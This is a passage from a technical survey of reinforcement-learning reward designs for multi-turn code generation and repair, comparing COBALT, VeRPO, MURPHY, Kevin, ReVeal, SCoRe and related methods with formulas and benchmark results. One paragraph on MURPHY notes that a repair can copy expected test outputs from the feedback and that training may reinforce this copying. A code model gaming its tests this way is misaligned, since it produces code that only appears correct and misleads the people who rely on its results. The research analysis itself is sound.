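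| 8B, μCode | 62.3% | 57.9% | 68.8% | 62.2% |

With one program per turn, μCode improves on the original model in two of the four comparisons and does worse in the other two. The 8-billion-parameter model's drop on HumanEval, from 60.4% to 57.9%, amounts to four problems and could easily be chance. But the original model solves 59.8% of HumanEval with a single attempt and no feedback, so these results show no sign that training taught the larger model to repair code. The larger model gained 3.4 points on MBPP, perhaps because it adapted to that benchmark's style, although the 1-billion-parameter model gained on HumanEval and lost slightly on MBPP.

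With five candidates per turn, μCode beats the original model in all four comparisons, by 2.2 and 7.4 points for the smaller model but only 0.7 and 1.0 for the larger one. These scores also depend heavily on how a candidate is chosen. When μCode's smaller generator writes five candidates for each MBPP turn, choosing one at random gives 37.9%. Choosing with the verifier alone raises this to 45.1%, with the public test alone to 49.8%, and with both to 50.7%.

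For the relabelling step, Jain and colleagues tried replacing the verifier's choice with a program that had passed all the tests. Surprisingly, this did not perform well in experiments with the 1-billion-parameter model. Training on both sets of targets worked better than training on the passing programs alone, and on MBPP the verifier's choices alone worked best.

It is surprising that choosing targets with the verifier works better than choosing them by test results, since the verifier learned from those same results and sometimes gets them wrong. One possible explanation is that the verifier can supply a target for every problem, even when the generator never wrote a correct program, and a nearly correct program may be better than no example. Another is that test results cannot rank several passing programs, while the verifier may prefer the more typical ones, which could be easier to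 learn from. The theory predicts neither effect, because its ideal expert maximizes the true reward. Jain and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to larger models, and that they trained on very few problems and only in Python.

### COBALT trains one new program at a time

Chen and colleagues also train each turn separately, but with reinforcement learning and without a verifier. They used two 8-billion-parameter reasoning models, R1-Distill and Qwen3. Both wrote poor episodes at first, with endless repetition or long reasoning inside code comments. The researchers therefore first trained each model on single attempts at competition problems from the TACO collection, then used the resulting models to produce the episodes for COBALT.

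These reference models generated 16 episodes for each problem, each with at most three turns. Chen and colleagues discarded problems for which all 16 first programs were correct, and episodes whose programs were all correct or all incorrect. They kept up to four varied episodes per problem and cut each into partial trajectories, which contain the problem and the programs and feedback up to some turn. Each reference model supplied about 13,000 partial trajectories for training.

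In the main training stage, the model receives a partial trajectory and writes 16 alternative next programs. The hidden tests grade each program immediately, and the episode ends. Chen and colleagues convert each pass rate into a stepped reward, then apply ordinary GRPO to the 16 programs. This setting is called a contextual bandit in reinforcement learning, because the learner sees a context, chooses one action and receives a reward, and its choice does not affect the next context.

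COBALT solves GRPO's comparison problem in multi-turn episodes. All 16 programs follow the same failed attempts and feedback, so their average reward is a sensible baseline. The method is also efficient because the slow alternation between writing and testing happens only once, during data collection, and the later training can run in parallel. All the training runs fit on a single machine with four H100 GPUs.

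The main theoretical concern is that the contexts come from an older model. As training changes the current model, it will start to write different first attempts and meet different failures. Chen and colleagues compare two objectives. Let $\bar{R}_\pi(s)$ be the average reward of the programs that the current model $\pi$ writes in state $s$. Both objectives average this quantity over states, with every turn counting equally:

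$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\left[\bar{R}_\pi(s)\right], \qquad J_{\text{step}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\bar{R}_\pi(s)\right].$$

The only difference is where the states come from. In $J$ they are the states that the current model reaches by itself, while in $J_{\text{step}}$ they come from the episodes of the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Let $\eta$ be the largest KL divergence allowed between the two models in any state. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy that maximizes $J_{\text{step}}$ falls short of the best achievable $J$ by at most

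$$2\sqrt{2}\,(T+1)\sqrt{\eta} = O(T\sqrt{\eta}).$$

The two objectives are equal for the reference model, and a small change in the model can change either only slightly. The proof relies on bounded rewards and the limit on KL divergence but not on one-step recoverability, so the same guarantee would hold for a task with irreversible mistakes. The proof also does not show that rewarding each attempt leads to the best final program, because $J$ is an average of the rewards from every turn.

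For three turns, the bound is about $11.3\sqrt{\eta}$. Since $J$ cannot exceed 1, the bound is informative only when $\eta$ is below roughly 0.008. Chen and colleagues report that the KL loss stayed below 0.0005 during training, which would limit the shortfall to about 0.25. However, the theorem requires the worst-case divergence over all states and treats a whole program as one action. If the reported loss is an average per token, as is usual in such training, the divergence over a response of several thousand tokens could be thousands of times larger, and the bound would be too large to be informative. The evidence for COBALT therefore has to come from its experiments.

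### COBALT's results

Chen and colleagues tested the models on 250 TACO problems kept out of training (TACO-Dev) and on 175 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new competition problems. The scores below are for the program at turn 8, which is the ninth program because COBALT numbers turns from 0.

| Training | R1-Distill, TACO-Dev | R1-Distill, LiveCodeBench | Qwen3, TACO-Dev | Qwen3, LiveCodeBench |
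|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.0% | 22.7% | 47.4% | 32.3% |
| Single attempts | 37.7% | 27.7% | 48.7% | 34.7% |
| COBALT | 43.2% | 31.7% | 54.5% | 38.5% |
| Single attempts, then COBALT | 46.4% | 31.2% | 56.9% | 37.9% |

On LiveCodeBench, COBALT improves on the base models by 9.0 and 6.2 points. Training on single attempts accounts for a good part of what is possible, though, and COBALT's lead over that is 4.0 and 3.8 points. The 95% confidence intervals for these two leads run from about 3 to 5 points. They cover the randomness of sampling answers from one trained model, but not the variation between training runs. (COBALT also scores about as well as two methods that train on whole episodes, in a comparison with different training data.)

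The scores at each turn suggest that the training mainly improves repairs. On LiveCodeBench, the Qwen3 model trained on single attempts rises from 29.8% at turn 0 to 34.6% at turn 8. Adding COBALT raises the starting score by one point, to 30.8%, and the final score by more than three, to 38.0%. The models also keep improving slightly beyond the longest histories they trained on. With COBALT, the Qwen3 model gains 6.6 points between turns 0 and 3, and another 0.6 by turn 8. On TACO-Dev, the gains are 9.2 and 1.1 points.

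Chen and colleagues also asked whether COBALT works only on problems that the reference model can usually solve. They grouped the TACO-Dev problems by recoverability, the share of the reference model's 16 episodes that contained at least one correct program. The Qwen3 model improved in every group. Its score rose from 2.1% to 7.9% where recoverability was below 25%, and from 30.1% to 57.4% where recoverability was between 25% and 50%. The gains were 16.3 points in the next group and 5.1 points in the easiest.

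These groups show that COBALT can help even when correct programs are rare, but they don't test one-step recoverability. An episode counts as recoverable even if its first program is correct and there is nothing to recover from, so the measure largely reflects how hard each problem is. A direct test would take several failed programs for the same problem, sample many repairs of each and compare the success rates. If the rates were nearly equal, one-step training would lose little by ignoring the differences. For the hardest problems, a final score of 7.9% after nine attempts at least shows that this model usually cannot write a correct program on the next turn.

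In another experiment, Chen and colleagues took 572 partial trajectories from TACO-Dev and compared the reference model's recorded next program with a new one from the COBALT model. The pass rate on hidden tests was 12.94% for the recorded programs and 25.06% for the new ones. Better earlier attempts cannot explain the difference, since both programs followed the same history. The size of the gain is less certain, because the selection process described above had removed episodes in which every program was correct, which may have made the reference model look worse than it is. Sampling new programs from the reference model as well would have controlled for this.

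Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model can't recover from some histories in one step, for instance when it has misunderstood the problem or the feedback contains too little information. Their method also needs a reference model that sometimes succeeds, and they don't present it as a substitute for exploration on problems where success is extremely rare. They tested it only on 8-billion-parameter models and self-contained programs. Training with COBALT also made the models more likely to follow incorrect test results.

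### Why immediate reward favours B

Programs A and B from the earlier example show what this kind of training ignores. Suppose each program's reward is the share of tests it passes, and GRPO compares only programs written from the same state. The table again leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

| Program | Reward | Average of its group | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt A | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
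| First attempt B | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Repair of A, 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| Repair of A, 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Either repair of B, 6 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Training on the final result favours A, because only A led to a solution. Immediate reward favours B, because B passes two more tests and A gets no credit for the successful repair. The model learns to write fewer programs like A while learning to repair them. With COBALT, the model can keep practising that repair even after it stops writing programs like A, because the histories come from the reference model.

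If one-step recoverability held for the actual model, this preference would do no harm, because A and B would give the same chance of success on the next turn. The four repairs in the example are too few to show whether those chances differ. Counting later turns would not necessarily reverse the preference. COBALT's multi-turn objective $J$ averages the reward over both turns, and with these pass rates it is 0.575 for episodes that start with A and 0.6 for those that start with B.

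μCode would favour neither program. If its verifier ranked the successful repair highest, the generator would learn to write that repair in every recorded state: after A, after B and on the first turn. The discovery made by way of A would become a first attempt, without any need to decide how much credit A deserved.

The preference for B also depends on giving credit for partly correct programs. If the reward were 1 for passing all ten tests and 0 otherwise, A and B would both earn 0, and one-step training would not favor either.

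## Giving credit for partly passed test suites

With an all-or-nothing reward, GRPO's advantages are all zero whenever a whole group fails, so the computing time spent on that group is wasted. Wang and colleagues measured this waste in multi-turn training on competition problems, with up to four turns per episode. Under a binary reward, 60–70% of the groups had identical rewards throughout. Under their own method, VeRPO, which gives credit for partly passed test suites, the share was below 25% for most of training. (Both figures include groups in which every episode succeeded, since these may have nothing to compare either.)

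A rival remedy keeps the binary reward and changes the sampling. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) discards groups that all succeed or all fail, and samples more problems until the batch is full. But this throws away the hardest problems. The alternative is to keep sampling the same problem until it has produced both a success and a failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that this takes

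$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

samples on average if each succeeds with probability $p$. That is 3 samples at $p = 0.5$, but 20 at $p = 0.05$ and 100 at $p = 0.01$. Partial credit costs almost nothing by comparison, because the test runner has already produced the results. VeRPO's extra calculations take about 0.1 seconds per training iteration.

### Why the plain pass rate can mislead

Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if program $i$ passes test $j$ and 0 if it fails, and let $w_j$ be the weight of that test. The reward for partial success is then $r_i = \sum_j w_j s_{ij}$. The plain pass rate gives each of the $m$ tests a weight of $1/m$. If $\rho_j$ is the share of programs in the group that pass test $j$, the group average and the advantage are

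$$\bar r = \sum_j w_j \rho_j, \qquad A_i = r_i - \bar r = \sum_j w_j (s_{ij} - \rho_j).$$

Wang and colleagues divide the tests at some threshold $\epsilon$ into $N_C$ "conquered" tests, with $\rho_j \ge \epsilon$, and $N_F$ "frontier" tests, with $\rho_j < \epsilon$. With equal weights $w$, the conquered tests contribute at least $\epsilon w N_C$ to the baseline $\bar r$, and the frontier tests contribute at most $\epsilon w N_F$. The gap is therefore at least $\epsilon w (N_C - N_F)$, which grows with the number of easy tests. Wang and colleagues call this cardinality bias. Easy tests tend to be the majority. On 58% of CodeContests problems, the model before training passed more than nine tenths of the tests at least 80% of the time.

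Suppose a problem has nine easy tests and one hard one, and the model writes ten programs. Each easy test is passed by nine of the programs, and the hard test by only one. The baseline is (9 × 0.9 + 0.1)/10 = 0.82, of which the hard test contributes 0.01. The program that passes the hard test fails two easy ones, so it scores 0.8 and has an advantage of −0.02. Two other programs pass only the nine easy tests, so they score 0.9 and have an advantage of +0.08. Training therefore makes the only program that passed the hard test slightly less likely.

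The size of the baseline is not really to blame, though, because subtracting a baseline does not change the direction of the average update. A test that every program passes, for example, adds the same amount to every reward and to the average, so it cancels out. The trouble lies in the objective. If $P_j$ is the model's probability of passing test $j$, training on the pass rate follows

$$\nabla J = \sum_j w_j \nabla P_j,$$

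and the nine easy tests have nine tenths of the weight. The program with the hard test lost out because failing two easy tests cost more than passing the hard one earned.

### How VeRPO weights the tests

VeRPO estimates each test's difficulty from the programs it has just sampled, across all episodes and turns for the problem. The weight of test $j$ is

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha \rho_j}}{\hat N(\rho_j) + \delta}, \qquad \hat N(\rho_j) = \sum_k \exp\left(-\frac{(\rho_j - \rho_k)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

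The numerator is larger for tests that fewer programs pass. With $\alpha = 2$, it is 1 for a test that no program passes and 0.14 for a test that every program passes. The denominator is roughly the number of tests of similar difficulty, because a test with the same pass share adds 1 and a test with a very different pass share adds almost 0. The width $\sigma$ is half the standard deviation of the pass shares, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

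In the example, $\hat N$ is 9 for each easy test and 1 for the hard one, so each easy test gets a weight of 0.018 and the hard test gets 0.82. The table compares the resulting advantages with those from the plain pass rate and from the numerator alone.

| Programs | Plain pass rate | Difficulty weight only | VeRPO's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passes 7 easy tests and the hard one | −0.02 | +0.56 | +0.72 |
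| Two pass 9 easy tests | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.07 |
| Seven pass 8 easy tests | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.08 |

Difficulty weighting alone is enough to reward the hard test here, but it can fail when there are more easy tests. Wang and colleagues give an example with 100 easy tests, which 95% of programs pass, and ten hard tests, which 20% pass. One program passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while another passes 50 easy and five hard. Difficulty weighting still gives the first a higher reward, 13.5 compared with 10.8. Dividing by the number of similar tests reverses the order, giving the first 0.13 and the second 0.41.

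*MiMo* (2025) used an earlier version of this idea, with a reward modeled on the subtask scores of the International Olympiad in Informatics. It groups each problem's tests into difficulty levels based on how often several models pass them before training. Under the strict scheme, a program earns a level's points only if it passes every test in that level and all easier ones. The soft scheme divides each level's points equally among its tests, so adding easy tests does not make the easy level worth more. VeRPO has no fixed levels and recalculates the weights as the model improves.

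It also adds an advantage for the final result. As Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) restate the method in *CodeLift*, the advantage of turn $t$ in episode $i$ is

$$A_{i,t} = (R_i - \bar R) + \beta\,(r_{i,t} - \bar r), \qquad R_i = \begin{cases} \gamma^{K_i} & \text{final program passes every test} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$K_i$ is the number of programs in the episode, and $\bar R$ is the average of $R_i$ over the episodes for the problem. With $\gamma = 0.95$, an early success earns slightly more than a late one. Every turn in an episode receives the same first term, which keeps training tied to full correctness. The second term, with $\beta = 1$, compares each turn's weighted reward with the average over all turns of all episodes.

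### Does partial credit help?

Wang and colleagues compared the reward designs in multi-turn training and tested the models on CodeElo, a benchmark of problems from the contest site Codeforces. The model trained using GRPO with a binary reward solved 31.61% of the problems. The table shows the results for the three kinds of partial credit, alone and with VeRPO's final-result term.

| Partial credit | Alone | With final-result term |
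|---|---|---|
| Plain pass rate | 29.41% or 33.36% | 35.75% |
| Difficulty weight only | 35.23% | 35.11% |
| VeRPO's weights | 37.62% | 40.44% |

One version of the paper reports a score of 29.41% for the plain pass rate by itself, which is below GRPO, and another reports 33.36%, which is above it. On LiveCodeBench, the plain pass rate scored 29.64%, GRPO scored 30.50%, and VeRPO's weights alone scored 31.14%. CodeElo therefore provides the strongest evidence that it helps to correct for the number of easy tests, because VeRPO's weights beat difficulty weighting there both with and without the final-result term.

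Other comparisons of the plain pass rate with a binary reward also disagree. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on single attempts, with 16 programs per problem, and changed only the reward. With GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the pass rate sped up early learning but ended with about the same score, 40.9% against 40.6% for the binary reward. With 16 tries per problem, its score was lower, at 55.6% against 57.6%. On Qwen3-4B, it scored 2.2 points lower than the binary reward with a single try. Weighting tests by difficulty did not help either, although the weights were fixed before training and did not correct for difficulty levels that contained many tests. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) found a small gain from the pass rate, 61.0% against 59.2% on LiveCodeBench, with eight samples per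 problem. Under a binary reward, smaller groups of samples more often provide no training signal, which may be part of the reason.

Li and colleagues' explanation is more about which failures are worth learning from than about counting tests. One of their problems asks, for each cell of a grid, for the product of all the other cells modulo 12345. A program that multiplies everything into one huge integer and then divides passes 84% of the tests before it runs out of time. Another program takes a better approach but has a bug and passes fewer. Rewarding the pass rate reinforces the first program over the second, even though the first needs a different algorithm and the second needs only a small fix.

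To see how common this is, they took 392 problems for which a group contained no correct program and had a language model compare each failed program with a correct solution. In 57.4% of the groups, at least one program with the wrong approach had a positive advantage while a nearly correct one had a negative advantage. The share fell as low as 21.5% with other judges and stricter instructions, so the conflict does occur, but how often is uncertain. They also applied one training update to each group and found that it barely changed the probability of the correct solution. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the solution was one particular text by another model, and a model could get closer to solving a problem without becoming more likely to write that text.

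VeRPO's weights would not necessarily fix this, because they depend only on how many programs pass each test. A slow program can pass a test that few others pass, and a nearly correct program can fail every test.

Partial credit seems to help most when it measures real progress and full success is rare. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a proof checker divides the claim that a program is correct into separate obligations, and the reward depends on how many the program satisfies. On code generation, the trained model produced verified programs in 93.5% of cases, against 71.0% with a binary reward. On repairing annotations, where the binary reward already worked well, the model scored 76.7% with partial credit and 75.2% with the binary reward.

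Xu and colleagues tried VeRPO's reward outside its original setting, on agents that fix bugs in software repositories. Training collapsed quickly when the reward was the plain pass rate. Most repository tests check features that already work, so the average penalty for breaking something was 3.71 times the average reward for progress, and 58.3% of the positive credit went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged. Training with VeRPO's reward did not collapse. The resulting agents scored 34.45% on SWE-bench Verified, about the same as the 34.63% with a binary reward. On the Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro, which need more complex changes, they scored 19.50%, compared with 16.54% for the binary reward. Xu and colleagues trained each method only once, so this three-point difference is weak evidence at most.

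Their own method, CodeLift, scored 38.30% and 20.16%. It groups tests passed by exactly the same patches and gives each group one weight. In a task from the pandas library, three tests checked for the same kind of warning, while two other required behaviours had one test each. A patch that only added the warnings passed more tests than a patch that got both other behaviours right, but CodeLift gave the first patch 0.375 and the second 0.625. VeRPO's groups are looser, because tests of unrelated behaviours share their weight if similar numbers of programs pass them.

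### A learned reward model collapses

A learned reward model can also score incomplete programs. Wang and colleagues tried AceCodeRM-7B from *ACECODER* (2025). This reward model starts from a 7-billion-parameter coding model and is trained on about 300,000 pairs of programs ranked by their test results. Single-attempt training with it finished normally, but in multi-turn training the share of tests passed stopped improving and then collapsed after about 190 steps. GRPO and VeRPO remained stable under the same conditions.

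Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the fixed reward model, which cannot reliably score every kind of program that training may produce. This is plausible, since each update moves the programs further from those the model was trained to score, and the next update then reinforces its scoring errors. μCode's verifier, by contrast, is trained on the generator's new programs in every round. But one collapse with one reward model does not show that learned rewards in general are unstable.

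### Why VeRPO does not pass credit between turns

VeRPO's partial credit for a turn ignores what happens in later turns. Wang and colleagues see no need to trace credit across turns, because they accept one-step recoverability (the idea that correct code can be written in a single turn after any failed attempt) and the tests can grade every turn directly. The objection to μCode's argument applies here too, since the actual model may have a better chance of recovering from some failures than from others.

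Grading the current program can penalize useful work, as one of Xu and colleagues' examples shows. An agent had to make the aiohttp library reject a certain encoding for an old version of HTTP. It added the necessary version check but forgot an import, and the number of passing tests fell from 65 to 63 out of 66. After it added the import, all 66 passed. CodeLift gave the first step a credit of −6/7, even though the final solution needed the version check. VeRPO's turn-level reward has the same weakness.

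The final-result term partly offsets this. For simplicity, we can assume that a program passing $n$ tests always passes the $n$ easiest. Across the four episodes that begin with programs A and B, VeRPO's turn-level reward is then about 0.17 higher for B, but the final-result term is 0.45 higher for A on average, so A has the higher average total. This advantage comes entirely from the episode in which the repair succeeds. When the repair of A fails, A and B receive the same final-result term, so B has the higher total.

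## Crediting an attempt for the repairs that follow it

A failed program can be worth more than its score if it makes the next attempt easier. For example, if a program crashes on an empty list and the error message points to the missing case, the next program may need only one extra line. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) ran into a version of this problem in *Kevin* when they trained a model to write GPU code in single attempts. Many of its programs were one syntax fix away from working but earned no reward, so training discouraged the model from writing them.

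GRPO-MT allows only one repair per failed program, so the credit for a useful failure depends heavily on luck. *MURPHY* addresses this by generating several repairs of the same program and checking how well they do.

### A tree of attempts and repairs

For each training problem, the model writes eight first attempts. The reward $r(v)$ of a program $v$ is the share of tests it passes. For each first attempt that fails at least one test, the model writes eight repairs, with the problem, the failed program and its feedback in the prompt. The result is a tree of up to 8 + 64 = 72 programs.

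*MURPHY* then works backwards from the last turn and gives each program an adjusted reward $\tilde r(v)$. Finished programs and last-turn programs keep their own reward. For a failed program $v$ with repairs $u_1, \dots, u_n$, there are two rules. The maximum rule, MARS, uses the best result that follows:

$$\tilde r(v) = \max\{r(v),\ \tilde r(u_1),\ \dots,\ \tilde r(u_n)\}.$$

The averaging rule, MERS, combines the program's own reward with the average for its repairs:

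$$\tilde r(v) = \frac{1}{Z(v)}\left(r(v) + \frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde r(u_i)\right).$$

With two turns, $Z(v)$ is 2 for a failed first attempt, which keeps the result between 0 and 1.

The adjusted rewards go into ordinary GRPO, which compares the eight first attempts with one another, and the eight repairs of a program with one another. The attempts in each group therefore share a prompt, as in COBALT, but here the failed programs come from the current model rather than an older one.

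During training, the same tests supply the reward and the feedback, so a repair can earn reward by copying an expected output. MARS may then pass this reward back to the program whose failure revealed the output. The final evaluation uses hidden tests, so copied answers would not raise the reported scores, but training could still reinforce copying.

### The best repair or the average repair

Program A from the running example passes four of ten tests, and its two repairs pass ten and five. Program B and both its repairs pass six. MARS gives A a reward of 1.0 and B a reward of 0.6. With $\gamma = 1$, MERS gives A (0.4 + 0.75)/2 = 0.575 and B (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6, so B ranks slightly above A. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the size of this gap. In a group containing only A and B, the higher-scoring program gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1 under either rule,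 although the rewards differ by 0.4 under MARS and only 0.025 under MERS.

The rules also estimate different things. Suppose rewards are all-or-nothing and each repair works with probability $p$. The average over the repairs then estimates $p$. The maximum over $n$ repairs is 1 whenever at least one of them works, which has probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each repair succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 57% for $p = 0.1$, 94% for $p = 0.3$ and 99.9% for $p = 0.6$. MARS therefore separates hopeless failures from slightly promising ones well, but it barely separates programs that are hard to repair from those that are easy to repair. A model in use usually writes one repair per turn, so its user cares about $p$. *MURPHY* justifies using the maximum by arguing that averaging obscures rare successes, which is a reasonable concern when nearly every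 repair fails.

The experiments compare the rules on two models. Each model is trained on 1,000 problems with two turns per problem, and tested with one attempt and with up to three.

| Model and rule | HumanEval, one attempt | HumanEval, up to three | MBPP, one attempt | MBPP, up to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, MARS | 79.7% | 86.6% | 44.7% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MERS, γ = 1 | 78.5% | 85.6% | 45.1% | 60.9% |
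| Qwen3-1.7B, MERS, γ = 0.9 | 78.7% | 84.8% | 46.5% | 60.5% |
| OLMo-2 7B, MARS | 45.5% | 52.2% | 29.3% | 39.7% |
| OLMo-2 7B, MERS, γ = 1 | 37.4% | 41.9% | 27.9% | 34.4% |

On Qwen3, the rules differ by about a point with three attempts, which is no more than the variation between repeated runs. On OLMo-2, MARS leads by 10.4 points on HumanEval and 5.3 on MBPP. Part of this gap may reflect a bad MERS run, because the model trained with MERS did worse on HumanEval than the untrained model, which scored 46.0% with three attempts.

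With two training turns, the repairs earn the same rewards under both rules, and only the credit for first attempts differs. On HumanEval, 8.1 points of the 10.4-point OLMo-2 gap are present on the first attempt, while on MBPP most of the gap appears later. This could mean that MARS taught the model to write first programs that are easier to repair, which is the purpose of the rule, but nobody tested this directly.

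### Pruning the tree

The tree grows quickly, and with a third turn it could contain 8 + 64 + 512 = 584 programs. *MURPHY* offers two ways to discard part of the tree before calculating the adjusted rewards. Both favour varied rewards, because a group in which every program has the same reward gives GRPO no training signal. IntraP keeps the programs within each group that contribute most to the variance of the rewards. InterP keeps the groups of repairs with the highest reward variance and drops the other groups entirely.

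In the Qwen3-1.7B experiments, IntraP kept 36 of the 72 programs and lowered the three-attempt scores by 2.3 points on HumanEval and 2.1 on MBPP. InterP kept 40 programs and lowered the scores by 0.4 and 0.8 points. It also cut the average training step from 72.7 to 57.2 seconds. Most of the saving came from the model update, which took 4.5 seconds instead of 17.5. Generating the programs took about 30 seconds either way, because the model has to write all the repairs before InterP can choose among them.

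InterP can remove the credit a failed program would get from successful repairs. If all eight repairs of a failed program succeed, their rewards have no variance, so InterP is likely to drop the group. Pruning comes before the backward pass, so the failed program then keeps only its own score. A program that passes four tests out of ten and is easy to fix would get 0.4 instead of 1.0. The small drop in the scores suggests that this did not matter much in these experiments.

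Three-turn training did not clearly help. Without pruning, it gave 83.9% on HumanEval and 62.2% on MBPP, against 86.6% and 62.0% for two turns.

### Discounting what comes later

A tree is not the only way to connect an attempt with its repairs. The return defined at the start of this reference already does so in a single episode, and Baronio and colleagues use it with a strong discount. Their model writes GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. A correct kernel does not end the episode, since a later one may be faster. Each kernel gets the score

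$$S = \begin{cases} 0.3 + \dfrac{T_{\text{baseline}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}} & \text{if it is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where the fraction is its speed relative to the standard PyTorch version.

They first tried to reward each turn by its own score, but this gave nothing to weak early kernels that led to fast ones. They also tried giving every turn the best score in the episode, which ignored what each turn had contributed. They then compared two compromises:

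$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{i-t} r_i \qquad \text{or} \qquad R_t = \max_{i = t, \dots, T} \gamma^{i-t} r_i.$$

For example, suppose the first kernel is wrong, the second is correct but runs at half the baseline speed, and the third runs at 1.5 times the baseline speed. Their scores are 0, 0.8 and 1.8. With $\gamma = 0.4$, the first kernel earns 0.32 + 0.29 = 0.61 under the sum and 0.32 under the maximum.

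The sum with $\gamma = 0.4$ improved most over eight turns, although its first turn was weaker. The maximum with $\gamma = 0.8$ did better with fewer turns. Baronio and colleagues chose the sum for the final model, Kevin, and trained it on 16 episodes of four turns per task. GRPO compared all 64 kernels for a task with one another, regardless of turn. This makes the baseline noisier than in a tree, because a first kernel's reward adds up four scores while a last kernel's reward includes only one.

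On 100 new tasks, with 16 episodes of eight turns each, Kevin's best kernels averaged 1.10 times the baseline speed. The same starting model reached 0.85 times after training on single attempts and 0.53 times without training. Both trained models found a correct kernel for 82% of the tasks, so Kevin is better evidence that multi-turn training helps models optimize programs than that it helps them repair programs.

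### Crediting the tests that exposed the error

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReVeal*, divide the credit more finely. Their model has no public tests and writes its own after each program. The next prompt includes the results. Let $p_t$ be the share of held-out tests that program $t$ passes, and let $v_t$ be the share of the model's own tests that a known correct solution passes. Everything the model writes in an episode earns an outcome reward of $5p_T$, plus 1 for a correct format or minus 1 for an incorrect one. On top of this,

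$$\text{program } t \text{ earns } \begin{cases} p_1 & t = 1 \\ p_t - p_{t-1} & t > 1, \end{cases} \qquad \text{the tests after it earn } v_t + (p_{t+1} - p_t).$$

If no further program follows, the tests earn only $v_t$.

The repair and the tests that led to it are therefore credited with the improvement, while the failed program receives credit only through the outcome reward. Jin and colleagues apply the test-writing reward $v_t$ only to the tests because this reward does not depend on the quality of the program. If it also counted for earlier programs, training could reinforce bad programs that happened to precede good tests.

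With up to eight turns, the 32-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 37.7% of LiveCodeBench and 30.4% of CodeContests. Training with the outcome reward alone gave 36.1% and 27.4%. The lead was smaller on a second model, at 0.9 points on an earlier LiveCodeBench set, and the 2025 version of *ReVeal* reported that lead as 0.5 points.

In early runs, rewarding later programs for improvement worked better than rewarding them for their own pass rate. This is odd, because the previous program's pass rate, $p_{t-1}$, is already fixed when the model writes program $t$, so subtracting it acts as a baseline and does not change the expected update. The difference must come from noise in the updates, an easier prediction task for the value network, or chance.

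### Bonuses for improvement and for early success

Improvement bonuses became prominent with SCoRe, the method in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Its aim was to stop a model from simply giving its best answer twice. There is no test feedback between the two attempts, only a standard request to look for errors. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the second attempt earns

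$$r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1),$$

with $\alpha$ ideally above 1. Correcting a wrong answer earns a large bonus, and spoiling a correct one brings an equally large penalty. An earlier training stage rewards only the second attempt and holds the first close to the original model. A recent reimplementation in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) used $\alpha = 10$.

Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, found that SCoRe's first stage collapsed on models with about a billion parameters. When the second answer of their small Qwen model was wrong, it was almost identical to the first in 93% of cases. They argue that holding the first answer in place therefore held the second in place too. Their own method, CoCoS, uses pass rates and gives both attempts the same reward:

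$$R = (r_2 - r_1) + \gamma r_1, \qquad \gamma = 0.5.$$

On MBPP, the Qwen model trained with CoCoS solved 45.0% of the problems on the first attempt and 54.2% on the second. With an all-or-nothing reward instead of the pass rate, the second-attempt score was 51.2%.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EXECCRITIC*, do the reverse and pay extra for getting it right at once. Their agent fixes bugs in software repositories. It writes a patch, sees the result of one fixed test, and can revise the patch up to five times. The whole episode earns

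$$r = \begin{cases} 1.5 & \text{first patch passes the fixed test and the full suite} \\ 1.0 & \text{a revised patch does} \\ 0.2 & \text{final patch passes only the fixed test} \\ 0.1 & \text{final patch is valid but fails the fixed test} \\ 0 & \text{no valid patch.} \end{cases}$$

Apart from the small amounts at the bottom, the expected reward is the chance of final success plus half the chance of immediate success. A one-point gain in final success raises it as much as a two-point gain in immediate success. VeRPO's discount of 0.95 per program also favors early success, but much more weakly.

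### Which first attempt each rule favours

The table applies these rules to programs A and B, averaging over each program's two repairs. Values are comparable only within a row, because the rules use different scales.

| Rule | Credit for A | Credit for B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final result only (RLEF, GRPO-MT) | 0 | −1 | A |
| Own pass rate | 0.4 | 0.6 | B |
| Own result, all-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | neither |
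| μCode's relabelling | none | none | neither |
| VeRPO, both terms | 0.57 | 0.29 | A |
| MARS | 1.0 | 0.6 | A |
| MERS, γ = 1 | 0.575 | 0.6 | B |
| Kevin's sum, applied to pass rates | 0.70 | 0.84 | B |
| Kevin's sum, wrong programs score 0 | 0.2 | 0 | A |
| ReVeal, without the format reward | 4.15 | 3.6 | A |
| SCoRe, α = 10, if the bonus counts for both attempts | 5.5 | 0 | A |
| CoCoS | 0.55 | 0.3 | A |
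| ExecCritic, if failed patches earn 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.1 | A |

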